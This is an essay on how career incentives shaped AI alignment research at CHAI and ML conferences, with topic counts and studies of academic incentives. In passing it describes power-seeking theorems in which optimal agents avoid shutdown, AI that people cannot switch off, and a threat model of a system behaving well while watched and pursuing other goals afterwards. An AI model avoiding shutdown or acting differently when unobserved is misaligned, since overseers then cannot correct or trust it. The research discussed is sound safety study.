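He needed a definition of power. Roughly, an agent has power in a state if it could do well from there, on average, across many possible goals. The theorems give conditions under which the best policy for most goals leads towards states that keep more options open.

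In a simple example, an agent has two possible moves. One leads to shutdown, and the other leads to a hub from which it can go to any of three other end states. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches. Each of the four end states, including shutdown, has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent does not discount the future, so only the reward of its final state matters, and the best policy is to go to the end state with the highest reward. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four lie beyond the hub, so going to the hub is optimal in 3/4 of draws.

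The agent avoids shutdown in most cases because shutdown is one outcome and the hub leads to three, not because it has an instinct for survival. With n end states beyond the hub, it avoids shutdown in n/(n + 1) of cases, or 99% when n is 99. Discounting weakens the effect. An agent that cared only about the next state would compare the hub itself with shutdown, and if the hub's reward came from the same distribution as shutdown's, it would choose the hub in half of draws.

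The argument also works without random rewards. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The largest number goes to shutdown in six of them and to a state beyond the hub in the other 18, so three quarters of the assignments favour the hub whatever numbers a designer starts with. Turner's theorems apply this kind of symmetry to much larger environments.

This clearly improved on the informal argument by showing which features of an environment make shutdown unattractive. But the result depends on how the model divides the world into states. If shutdown also had three distinguishable end states, each with its own reward, going to the hub would be optimal in only half of draws. The theorems also concern optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. "Most goals" means most goals in a mathematical set, and developers do not choose goals from that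 set at random.

The paper received a spotlight at NeurIPS in 2021, Turner's second. That year the conference ran its second consistency experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same set of submissions. About 89% of the orals and spotlights chosen by one committee would not have received that distinction from the other. A hiring committee should therefore be careful about reading much into a spotlight, though the result is not evidence about the merits of Turner's paper.

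Turner then tried to recover some of the lost scope. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the argument from optimal agents to many other ways of making decisions. This version depends on whether someone can redirect the decision-maker towards different outcomes by changing its settings.

But by 2022 he wished he had stopped working on both side effects and power-seeking much earlier. He considered the power-seeking work better than nothing, but could not imagine anyone later crediting it with solving alignment. The researcher who had agreed with him about impact measures disagreed here, and thought others might use the theorems to design systems without an incentive to seek power. That researcher had often recommended the paper to colleagues at DeepMind, because they took a formal NeurIPS paper more seriously than Omohundro's essay. CHAI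 wanted this kind of influence from mainstream conferences.

### What Turner thought had gone wrong

Turner blamed his choice of problems on his own habits, not on his university's degree requirements or the job market. He had stayed with familiar questions because they had "well-defined boundaries" and because he enjoyed proving new theorems, whether or not they mattered for alignment. In 2019 Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student at CHAI, suggested that Turner draw a picture of the whole alignment problem. The idea made Turner uncomfortable, and he told himself it would be better to read more papers first.

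He also thought he had tried too hard to seem smart and defensible. He had felt insecure about his credentials when he entered the field and had decided to earn respect first. But many of the critics he feared were readers of his forum posts, not conference reviewers. He worried about upvotes and about leaving a gap in his argument that a commenter could use to discredit it. Forum posts have no page limit or acceptance rate, but their readers also pushed him towards claims he could defend completely.

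Turner's account is a reason to doubt that academic requirements alone made alignment research narrower. It is not conclusive, because people don't always know why they chose a problem, and a doctoral programme may reward well-defined work so consistently that students come to prefer it. Turner was proud of learning to write academic papers and of his two spotlights, so conference success clearly mattered to him. One reader thought he was too hard on himself, arguing that new researchers normally build credibility with careful work before they take risks.

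Turner began taking such risks as he finished his degree. In spring 2022 another researcher, Quintin Pope, brought him a new theory about how people come to have their values and what this might mean for AI. Turner gave it about a 5% chance of leading fairly directly to a solution to alignment. Earlier he would have worked out the details before saying anything in public. This time he decided to promote the theory at once, although he thought he would probably end up looking a little silly. He then moved to Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI.

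## Which alignment questions gained and which lost

Turner blamed his own habits for the questions he chose. If conference reviewing and career requirements also influenced such choices across the field, questions that suit a short paper with a measurable result should be common at conferences, and other questions should stay on forums or attract few researchers. Several studies have counted topics, though each used different texts and a different definition of safety.

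### Forum posts and preprints in 2022

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) compared 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum with 707 papers on arXiv, using software to group the texts into five clusters by similarity of subject. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv.

This compares the two outlets directly, but it is weak evidence of what conferences accept because arXiv does not require peer review. The cluster sizes also add up to 3,201, although there were only 2,845 posts and papers, and Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the difference. The general tendency is therefore more reliable than the size of any one cluster.

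Forum posts made up a large part of alignment research at the time. According to *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, about half of the people whom Thibodeau and colleagues surveyed in 2022 called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. The figure is second-hand and depends on who answered the survey, but it suggests that counts of conference papers miss a lot of alignment research.

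### Peer-reviewed work up to 2023

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh surveyed mainly peer-reviewed papers. In November 2023 they searched the Web of Science and Scopus databases for AI papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found more by following citations from 11 influential works, including CHAI's first paper on assistance games. They kept 383 of the 2,783 papers, dropping those that did not state a need for safe AI or that concerned one narrow application.

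They then sorted the papers by the risk each one addressed. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system fails on corrupted, mislabelled or unusual data. The next most common were a lack of monitoring, which includes research on opaque models, and systems built to the wrong requirements. The least common of the eight risks was "undesirable behavior", which covers existential risk and agents that resist correction, rewrite their own code or tamper with their reward signal. The alignment forums have long been concerned with all of these topics.

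The search terms partly explain this order. "Robust" is an ordinary word in statistics, so it brings in many papers about noisy data. A paper on decision theory that used none of the three terms could be included only through citations. By method, the largest group of papers developed and tested algorithms, and only about 10% presented theoretical algorithms with proofs.

### Ten conferences from 2020 to 2025

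*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) contains the most recent count. Its main finding is that safety research almost never deals with racial harm, but its data also show which safety topics conferences accepted. Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences, 59% of them from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. One language model picked out candidates from the titles and abstracts. A second kept the 2,182 papers in which safety was at least as important as the other goals, and gave each a main topic.

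| Main topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how a model works internally) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find failures) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot easily check) | 113 | 5.2% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 91 | 4.2% |
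| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 37 | 1.7% |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 | 0.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 6 | 0.3% |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 2 | 0.1% |
| All others | 57 | 2.6% |

The ten conferences published about six agent foundations papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. Over the same period, the total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, so the share on agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Agent foundations also grew more slowly than the conferences themselves, which nearly tripled in size. Almost everyone who started publishing safety papers worked on other topics. Interpretability and monitoring together grew from about 19 papers to more than 400.

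The topic labels are fairly reliable, since a second model, from another company, put 85% of the papers it checked in the same broad group. The total number of safety papers is less certain. The two models' classifications often differed on whether safety was central enough to a paper, and the definition of safety is narrow. It excludes robustness research on ordinary image classifiers, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh include. Only 27% of the papers labelled as safety in an earlier, broader count fell into Silva and Oduro's safety class.

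The definition also concerns "highly capable" systems, so a language model reading abstracts could miss alignment papers that do not mention such systems. Some researchers had reason not to mention them. Dan Hendrycks, a former CHAI student, and three colleagues wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for an academic audience. Hendrycks and a co-author later explained that many of these readers would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. So the count for the early years is probably too low, particularly for papers on robots and reward functions.

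### Questions that suited conferences

Researchers had already published work on learning rewards from human behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had presented algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do, at ICML in 2000. A CHAI student could therefore compare a new method with established ones. The researcher gives a simulated person a known reward function, runs the method on that person's actions, and measures how well it recovers the reward. This gives a numerical result without requiring anyone to determine what real people want.

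Robustness is even easier to measure. A researcher tests a classifier on clean images and then on corrupted ones, and reports the loss of accuracy. A benchmark packages such a test for other groups to run, and each group that uses it has a reason to cite the benchmark's paper. Reviewers can judge either kind of work without an opinion about future AI.

Interpretability researchers can study existing models, including small ones that a student can afford to train. They can test an explanation by changing one component and checking whether the model's output changes as predicted. About 38% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count analysed a model's internals.

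Chat models then let researchers count instances of misbehaviour. A red-teaming paper can report how often an attack succeeds, and a paper on alignment training can compare a model's answers before and after training. Silva and Oduro link the growth of both topics to the deployment of these models. They also found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, while about 1% studied people.

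### Questions that were harder to publish

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about and so cannot hold a complete model of it. Other agents may be able to copy such an agent or read its code, and it may be able to change that code. Much of the work is finding good definitions, so there is no dataset and usually no earlier method to beat. A researcher may spend a year on it and end with a clearer statement of the problem, which is hard to present as a result.

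Decision theory is rigorous and has plenty of theorems. The history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* traces formal work on AI existential safety to the 2000s, when researchers began using decision theory and Bayesian reasoning. But a theorem about how an ideal agent should choose does not make any trained system perform better, and many of the people best able to check it work in logic, economics or philosophy.

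Conceptual threat models describe how an AI system might cause a disaster. For example, a system might behave well during training because its overseers are watching, and pursue other goals once they stop. The argument has several uncertain steps, and nobody can test all of them before such a system exists. Researchers can now test some steps on language models, for example by checking whether a model deceives an evaluator. Even so, the ten conferences accepted only 14 papers in six years that were mainly about scheming and deception.

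Research on many interacting AI systems is difficult because the researcher has to choose the other agents, and a different choice may reverse the result. There is also no single score for success when the people affected want different things. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents together, is still a popular conference subject, but only 19 papers address the safety of such groups of agents.

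Ease of measurement does not explain the whole table. Dangerous-capability evaluations and control experiments use existing language models and produce clear numbers, yet together they account for only 13 papers. Both are young subjects, and many of the people who study them work at companies and nonprofits that can publish reports themselves. These researchers may skip conferences because they don't need the credential. That would fit the idea that career requirements bring papers to conferences, but the counts don't show who chose not to submit.

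### Critch's ranking and the ARCHES report

Andrew Critch, a research scientist at CHAI, thought that the popular questions were often not the useful ones. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he gave each of ten research areas a score out of 10 for how much further work would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He also scored their educational value and how neglected they were, and called all the scores "entirely subjective".

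| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
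| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Computational social choice studies algorithms for making group decisions from individual preferences. Preference learning covers much of what CHAI published. Critch expected companies to use such methods mainly to model customers and sell them things. He also argued that progress on alignment in general would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties about them. About half of his reason for writing the post was a worry that alignment research usually considered one person and one AI system, which he thought inadequate for a world with many people and many AI systems.

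Interpretability, the largest topic at the conferences, shares the ranking's highest score for helpfulness, while agent foundations, a neglected theoretical topic, scores only 3. Critch scored agent foundations low because he thought a better understanding of decisions could also help people build harmful systems or manipulate public opinion. He gave it the highest educational value because its researchers do the most to question the assumptions behind other safety work.

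Critch uses a calculation to illustrate the importance of agent foundations. In his example, people carry out some AI operation a million times, and a single failure would be catastrophic. If failures are independent, the chance that all the operations are safe is p^1,000,000, where p is the chance that each one is safe. For a 55% chance that all are safe, p must be about 99.99994%, or about six failures in ten million. A benchmark with 10,000 trials would probably show no failures at that rate, or at a rate ten times higher. Researchers therefore could not use an experiment of the usual size to distinguish an acceptable system from an unacceptable one, which is why Critch wanted a better theory of the operations.

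Critch's scores for helpfulness and neglect in 2020 have a correlation of about 0.5 across the ten areas, so he tended to see the more helpful areas as more neglected. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because he judged the neglect of some areas, including interpretability, relative to their value, which builds part of the correlation into the scores.

His forecasts have held up well so far. He expected interpretability to become much less neglected, and conference papers on it multiplied. He did not expect academic work on agent foundations to grow much without encouragement, and the number of conference papers on it rose from about six to about eight. But his explanations concern markets more than universities. He thought research on robustness and human preferences would get attention anyway, because companies need robust products and advertisers have always wanted to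 know what people prefer. His interview with the Future of Life Institute also covered which alignment problems industry would solve unprompted.

Critch formed these views mostly while writing *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, known as ARCHES, with David Krueger. CHAI announced the report in May 2020. It discusses 29 research directions, gives an analogy and examples of current work for each, and considers how each could lower or raise existential risk. Critch and Krueger wrote mainly for AI researchers who already had some interest in the subject, and observed that much of the thinking about it was still informal or non-technical.

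ARCHES also introduced the term "prepotence". On a web page about the report, also titled *ARCHES*, Critch describes prepotent AI roughly as AI that transforms the world and that people would find impossible or very difficult to switch off, even if they worked together. It need not be as intelligent as a person. Researchers could therefore discuss loss of control, as the off-switch paper had, without first agreeing that superhuman machines were coming. But ARCHES surveyed 29 research directions, too many for an eight-page conference paper, and it stayed a preprint.

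### Theory that passed peer review

Academia did not exclude all foundational work. CHAI, an academic group, planned research on embedded agency. Critch estimated that about half of the world's progress on agent foundations came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but he also cited good work from Vincent Conitzer's group at Duke and Joseph Halpern's at Cornell. Both university groups could draw on game theory, which has its own peer-reviewed outlets and accepted standards of proof. The influential papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review include one on corrigibility and another on agents that can modify their own code.

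These papers, like the off-switch and power-seeking papers, state their problem as mathematics about agents that maximise a utility or reward. Reviewers evidently did not object to corrigibility or self-preservation as topics. The format was a greater obstacle for researchers who did not yet know what to prove. A student could also avoid much of the problem by joining a game theory or logic group, but the resulting papers would count for less with a hiring committee that wanted machine learning.

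### Why topic counts cannot settle the cause

All these counts leave out papers that conferences rejected and papers that nobody wrote. A topic may be rare because reviewers disliked it, because authors published elsewhere, or because few people wanted to study it. Researchers also choose topics that interest them and that they have the data and computing power to study. A student can attack an open chat model with modest resources, so red-teaming might have grown even if no university considered publication counts. The studies also do not separate job-seeking students from tenured professors, and comparing them would provide the most direct evidence about career requirements.

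Company papers provide a partial check on the effect of academic hiring, because company researchers do not face tenure committees. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers research on generative AI, such as language models, from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 14% of academic papers (438 of 3,140) and 20% of company papers (255 of 1,272). The company papers were concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, and gave little attention to policy or the risks of deployed systems. Researchers outside universities therefore also favoured questions they could test on existing models. However, their employers sell those models, and many of these researchers learned to choose questions during a doctorate. A sample limited to generative AI also leaves out most work on embedded agency and decision theory by either group.

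## How much of the change career requirements explain

Counts of published papers show which alignment questions reached the ML conferences, but not what researchers would have done under other career requirements. Suppose thesis committees, hiring departments and tenure reviewers had given a good forum post, technical report or journal article as much credit as a conference paper, and nothing else had changed. If career requirements drove the change, researchers would then have sent fewer alignment papers to the ML conferences and worked on different questions.

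Either half of this claim could be true without the other. A student might choose a question freely and then submit the paper to NeurIPS only to improve their CV. Another might choose a safe question to please an advisor and be content with a preprint.

Career requirements also can't be the only cause, because departments had already been rewarding conference papers for about thirty years when CHAI opened. Around 2016, there was a change in who did alignment research. People could write forum posts without a committee's approval, but CHAI's doctoral students had committees and needed jobs, so the existing requirements began to affect alignment research. Something else must have brought those students to the subject first.

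### What each explanation predicts

There are at least four other explanations for the move to conferences, and they differ in who would have submitted papers and which research questions would have become more common.

| Explanation | Who should submit to ML conferences | Which questions should gain |
|---|---|---|
| Academic career requirements | Mainly students and untenured professors | Questions that reliably yield several papers, until the researcher has a secure post |
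| Persuading mainstream researchers | Tenured professors and nonprofit staff as well as students | Questions that other AI researchers recognise as part of their field |
| Jobs at companies | Students who want those jobs, if employers care about the venue | Questions about systems that companies build |
| Language models | Anyone with access to a model, mostly since 2020 | Experiments on existing models |
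| Funders' preferences | Whoever receives the grants | Questions that funders want answered |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A student who wanted both a professorship and mainstream readers had two reasons to submit to NeurIPS, and either would have been enough. Career requirements did motivate that student, but the student would have submitted there without them.

### Persuasion without a degree at stake

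CHAI said it chose mainstream conferences to persuade the field. The best check on that explanation is what people did when they wanted to persuade but had no academic career to protect. Russell already had tenure. Before CHAI existed, researchers at MIRI, which awards no degrees, took their paper on corrigibility to an AAAI workshop, which could bring them readers but would help little in hiring. Adam Gleave's nonprofit FAR AI later worked on the paper about attacking Go programs that appeared at ICML in 2023.

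Nonprofit staff are an imperfect comparison, because many trained at universities and some may want to go back. In an online forum discussion about journal publishing, a commenter who works in a chemistry laboratory had the impression that too many people in independent AI safety groups already focused on the status of top conference papers. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that researchers can want the credential even when no committee requires it.

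The career requirements of mainstream researchers also help explain why alignment researchers who wanted to persuade them published at ML conferences. Mainstream researchers read and attend these conferences partly because their own careers depend on publishing there. If departments had rewarded journal articles instead, CHAI would probably have found its audience in journals. Career requirements therefore affected the whole field more than they affected CHAI's students, and only the effect on the students is in dispute here.

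Persuasion explains the choice of venue better than it explains the number of papers. A group that wants to change minds needs some convincing papers at a conference, but it doesn't need each student to be first author of several.

### Where new doctorates find work

Most people who earn a computing doctorate in the United States don't take an academic job. In the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, American departments reported 2,093 new computing doctorates for 2024–25 and knew what 1,515 of these graduates did next. Among those 1,515 graduates, 935 (61.7%) went to industry and 488 (32.2%) to academia. Most of the others worked for governments or for themselves.

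Departments did not know the jobs of 578 of the 2,093 graduates, so industry's share could be anywhere from 45%, if none of them went to companies, to 72%, if all of them did. The job figures also cover all of computing, and the survey does not report employment separately for AI and machine learning, which produce the largest share of new doctorates.

Academic jobs include more than professorships. Universities were hiring roughly 250 computer science professors a year in 2022, which would be about one for every eight of these graduates, although the two figures come from different years and different sets of universities. More of CHAI's former students went to companies than became professors, which fits the national pattern.

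Most students go on to work at companies. If companies want the same conference papers, students would have written many of them even without academic requirements. If companies don't care where a paper appeared, a student who is sure they want a company job has little career reason to submit one to a conference.

The second possibility has some anecdotal support. In the same forum discussion, a commenter describing OpenAI from the inside wrote that people there care first about what someone has done at the company, and then about whether their published work is "cool". According to the commenter, they care little whether a paper appeared at NeurIPS or only on arXiv, and they mostly find publishing a hassle and have a low opinion of reviewers.

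However, this commenter was describing what colleagues respect, and recruiters may use other criteria. An employee can show colleagues what they have built, while a student applying for a job may need a conference paper to get an interview. DeepMind hired Rohin Shah despite his short publication list, but he also had his newsletter to show.

The commenter had also seen many people's values drift after they joined AI companies, because they were seeking status there. If this is common, career pressure would still affect which questions researchers choose even if academic requirements ended. Those who expect to work at companies might choose questions that would impress people there.

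### Language models arrived too late to explain the first papers

Career requirements cannot explain the speed of recent growth. Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers grew almost 38-fold between 2020 and 2025. Over the same period, computer science doctorates rose by about half, from 897 to 1,351, at the departments the Computing Research Association uses to measure trends. Of those departments' American graduates with known jobs, 60.4% went into industry in 2020 and 61.4% in 2025, so a general move towards company jobs doesn't explain the growth either.

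Language models fit this timing far better, since the topics that grew most were ones researchers could test on them.

CHAI began publishing at ML conferences in 2016, mostly on questions that researchers could study in small simulated worlds. Language models came too late to explain why CHAI started publishing there, so there must have been other causes, such as persuasion or career incentives.

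Language models also do not explain why researchers sent their experiments to conferences when they could have just posted them. The paper on emergent misalignment found that training a language model on a narrow harmful task can make it misbehave much more widely. One of its authors said in the forum discussion that the team sent an early version to ICML, which accepted it, and then posted the paper on arXiv and thought they were finished. An editor at *Nature* later asked whether they wanted to submit it there, and they saw no reason to refuse.

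The emergent misalignment team first submitted to ICML, their field's usual venue, and approached *Nature* only after an editor invited them. In many sciences this order would be strange. The chemist in the discussion expected a single first-author *Nature* paper to give decent odds of a lifelong academic career. One anecdote can't show why the team chose ICML, but it fits a custom that researchers follow without much thought. Career requirements helped establish that custom, which may now influence people who no longer need the credential.

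### What funders can change

Funders made CHAI possible, and they have a large indirect role in its papers because university grants pay for doctoral students, who write papers. But funding doesn't explain why a particular paper went to NeurIPS instead of a journal, unless donors asked for conference papers or judged the centre by them.

Changing the terms of a grant seems to have little effect on how researchers work. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at 150 of the largest American research universities how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would change their research. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Realistic changes in a grant's terms, of about 15% to 30%, changed the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

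Respondents may not act on the intentions they reported, and the survey did not include students. Still, Myers and Tham conclude that the design of grants affects who seeks them more than what recipients do. Alignment funders probably also had more influence by supporting universities than by asking for particular kinds of papers. The result for untenured professors also suggests that several years of guaranteed money may not make students bolder if they must look for a job at the end.

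### Rewards for publishing and the choice of venue

The closest evidence on whether rewards change where scientists submit papers comes from the journal *Science*. *Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) studied submissions to the journal from 30 countries between 2000 and 2009. Eleven of these countries introduced policies during that period that rewarded publication in international journals. Submissions from a country were on average 22% higher after it introduced such a policy, controlling for fixed differences between countries, worldwide trends and spending on university research.

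The type of reward made a difference, as The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011) reported.

| Reward for publishing | Change in submissions | Change in papers published |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus to the author | +46% | No increase |
| More money for the institution | +24% | No clear effect |
| Promotion or higher salary | +12% | +34% |

Cash rewards led people to submit more papers to *Science*, but the journal rejected the additional papers. Career rewards led to a smaller increase in submissions but more accepted papers, perhaps because a career depends on work over many years.

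The last row depends on two countries, Germany and Spain, because only they introduced career rewards in this period. In one of the researchers' checks, the link between career rewards and submissions was no longer statistically significant. Franzoni and colleagues state that they cannot test for causality, since other reforms may have come at the same time.

An effect of 12% would be far too small to account for alignment's move to conferences. But German and Spanish scientists already had good reasons to want a paper in *Science* before the reforms, and the new policies only added to those reasons. A computing student without conference papers has little else to show a faculty search committee, so removing the requirement for them could have a much larger effect. The study shows that career rewards can change where people submit, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect in computer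 science.

### What professors do after tenure

If career requirements control research, professors should behave differently once they have met the last one, tenure. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American professors in 15 disciplines for the five years before and after they received tenure. Their output rose steeply before tenure and typically peaked the year before it. It then stayed high in laboratory fields and fell in fields such as mathematics and economics.

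This break appeared at tenure whether the professors had finished their doctorates six or fourteen years earlier, so their ages do not explain it. Graduates of similar doctoral programmes who had gone to Europe or to American government laboratories did not show the same sharp change, and neither did university staff who were not eligible for tenure.

Their research topics changed more gradually. About two thirds of the professors took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped one. Almost all kept working on an earlier topic. Their later papers combined earlier work in more unusual ways and were less likely to be among the most cited 5%, as one would expect if they were taking more risks. But Tripodi and colleagues found no obvious sharp break in novelty at tenure.

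This suggests that tenure requirements affect the number of papers professors publish more than the topics they study. But the study is correlational and leaves out everyone who failed to get tenure. It also covers people who had been choosing questions under career pressure for a decade or more. A researcher who picks a safe alignment question as a student may still be working on it after tenure. If so, a gradual change in topics would hide the early influence of career pressure.

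### Scientists with time to fail

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) studied biomedical scientists whose funders judged them differently. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically gave three-year grants for specified projects and rarely renewed them without results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded people instead of projects, usually for five years at first, and let them change direction. It expected them to take risks, and their recent output had no significant effect on whether they kept their funding at the first renewal.

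Howard Hughes investigators submitted only five papers for each renewal, although they published an average of 29 in their first five years. The CRA similarly advises tenure committees to judge three to five publications, so the programme gives some idea of what might happen if computing departments followed that advice.

The study covered 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group was 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still needed ordinary grants. The researchers dropped people with no good counterpart in the other group, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators, then compared how much each group's output had changed.

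| Outcome | Howard Hughes investigators compared with prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers among the most cited 5% | +55% |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | +97% |
| Papers that did worse than any the scientist had published before | +35% |
| Overlap between the subjects of earlier and later papers | About 10% lower |

The last two rows are weaker evidence because they compare the groups directly instead of measuring the change within each group. Still, if the institute had merely chosen better scientists, they should have had more successes and fewer failures. They had more of both, as one would expect from people taking bigger risks.

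This doesn't settle the cause, because the institute did not choose investigators at random. Its judges may have recognised people who were about to try something new. The investigators also had more money and published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that attributing the results to incentives takes "an interpretive leap".

The results are even harder to apply to doctoral students. A typical Howard Hughes investigator was near tenure and ran a laboratory of 10 to 25 people, which could pursue several ideas at once, whereas a student has one or two projects. The investigators' output also took four or five years after appointment to exceed the comparison group's. That is about the length of a doctorate, so a student with the same freedom might be looking for a job before the benefits appeared. The study suggests that some established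 professors would choose bolder questions if they had more time to produce results, but it is weaker evidence that their students would.

### Why risky questions are rare

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, measured how often scientists take such risks by recording which chemicals appeared together in about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts. From 1983 to 2008, only 14.2% of these pairings were new. This share hardly changed, even though the number of unexplored pairings grew enormously.

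Papers with only known pairings of chemicals averaged 8.38 citations, papers with a new pairing of known chemicals averaged 11.00, and papers with a new chemical averaged 12.90. For a scientist who wants only citations, a new pairing is therefore worth attempting if it succeeds at least 76% as often as a known one (8.38/11.00), and a new chemical if it succeeds at least 65% as often (8.38/12.90). Foster and colleagues doubted that risky projects succeed that often, and concluded that the extra citations do not make up for the risk. They could not measure the success rates, because failed projects left no papers to count.

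An ambitious project is harder to justify for a student who needs a certain number of papers. Extra citations often arrive after the student has applied for jobs, and a committee that counts papers ignores them. For this student the figure is 100%, meaning that an ambitious project is worth attempting only if it is as likely to succeed as a safe one that takes the same time.

However, the study does not compare scientists under different career rules, so it can't show that those rules made them cautious. The scientists also took more risks than a wish for citations could explain, perhaps because they hoped for a major discovery. Winners of scientific prizes had taken such risks more often than others. Many alignment students chose the subject because they thought it important, which also gave them a reason to accept some risk to their careers. A new pairing of chemicals is also only loosely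 comparable to an alignment question that nobody yet knows how to formalise.

### Judging venue and topic separately

Career requirements probably increased the number of alignment papers at ML conferences substantially, but they were probably not what first brought alignment there. CHAI's leaders wanted mainstream readers and would have sent their most important papers to those conferences anyway. Without the requirements, students would probably have submitted fewer papers, and fewer students would have spent a year or more resubmitting rejected ones. Some would have stopped at a preprint or a forum post. This judgment deserves moderate confidence because it rests on a well-documented rule and on what nonprofits and tenured professors did, but nobody has compared similar alignment students under different rules.

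The evidence that career requirements changed researchers' topics is weaker, and it differs by period. Before language models became the main object of study, career requirements plausibly pushed students towards questions that they could finish and divide into papers. The studies of professors and biomedical scientists support this, but CHAI's wish to convince other researchers would have favoured similar questions, and Alex Turner blamed his own habits for his choices. Career requirements perhaps had a modest influence in those years, though this is a low-confidence estimate.

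Career requirements have probably been a minor cause of the change in topics since about 2020. Language models explain the timing better, and company researchers changed topics in a similar way. Career requirements may still help explain why so few students work on agent foundations, since those who do miss out on the easier papers that can now be written about language models.

The publication records of CHAI graduates may be better evidence. Several became assistant professors, and researchers could compare what and where they publish before and after tenure.

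## Whether the pressure helps or harms alignment research

Career requirements probably led students to write more conference papers on alignment and may have influenced which questions they chose. Researchers disagree about whether this was good for the field. They argue mainly in forum posts and interviews, and most of their evidence is personal experience. Several are also defending a path they took themselves. For example, Adam Gleave enjoyed his PhD and recommends doing one, while David Krueger, co-author of the ARCHES report, recommends the academic career he chose.

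### Questions that fit current systems

In *The role of academia in AI Safety*, PabloAMC (2022) argued that alignment should become a respected academic field with more peer-reviewed papers. Simon Skade replied in the comments that the need to publish pushes researchers to study what they can do with current machine learning systems and neglect more uncertain long-term work. He said it also pushes them to pick subproblems they can finish quickly instead of working on the core difficulties. Skade expected AGI to be quite different from current systems, so he doubted that research on current ones would help much.

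PabloAMC thought this was exaggerated. He or she argued that academics ask for well-defined problems and concrete solutions, which any field needs to progress. Deep learning also looked to PabloAMC like the only viable path to AGI, and if Skade were right about future systems, CHAI's research on learning preferences would be useless too. PabloAMC accepted that some researchers would aim at the wrong measure, but preferred that to a field that could hardly measure its progress.

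Another commenter, Lukas Gloor, warned that concrete problems can be simplified too much. Researchers may then solve them without solving alignment, and mislead others into thinking alignment is easy. The off-switch game carries some of this risk, since its robot accepts shutdown only while it is unsure what people want.

The most capable AI systems since 2022 have still been large neural networks, which supports PabloAMC's view of what kind of system is worth studying. It doesn't address Skade's complaint about quick subproblems, because a student can experiment on the right kind of system and still avoid the hard question.

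Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, took a middle position. He thought some projects on his own list suited universities and others were a terrible fit, so he wanted people to decide case by case. He also disagreed that the field could simply choose to have well-defined problems, arguing that it lacked them because nobody had found the right ones yet.

Jaime Sevilla suggested that the alignment community write problem statements and benchmarks for academics to solve. He cited as a model ImageNet, an image-recognition contest that gave computer vision researchers a common target. Byrnes answered that the study of neural networks' inner workings had been well defined for at least two years, yet much of the progress had come from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Sevilla pointed out that academics had developed SHAP and LIME, two methods for explaining a model's predictions. Both were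 right about their examples, so a clear problem may attract academics even if universities aren't the best place to solve it.

### Incentives inside and outside universities

Gleave and colleagues recommend the PhD but call academic incentives "mostly unrelated to real-world impact". They think a doctorate teaches students to predict whether a project will work, but does very little to help them judge whether the result would matter for safety. They make an exception for programmes where other students or professors care about alignment, and advise everyone else to learn to judge this through workshops, safety organisations or internships.

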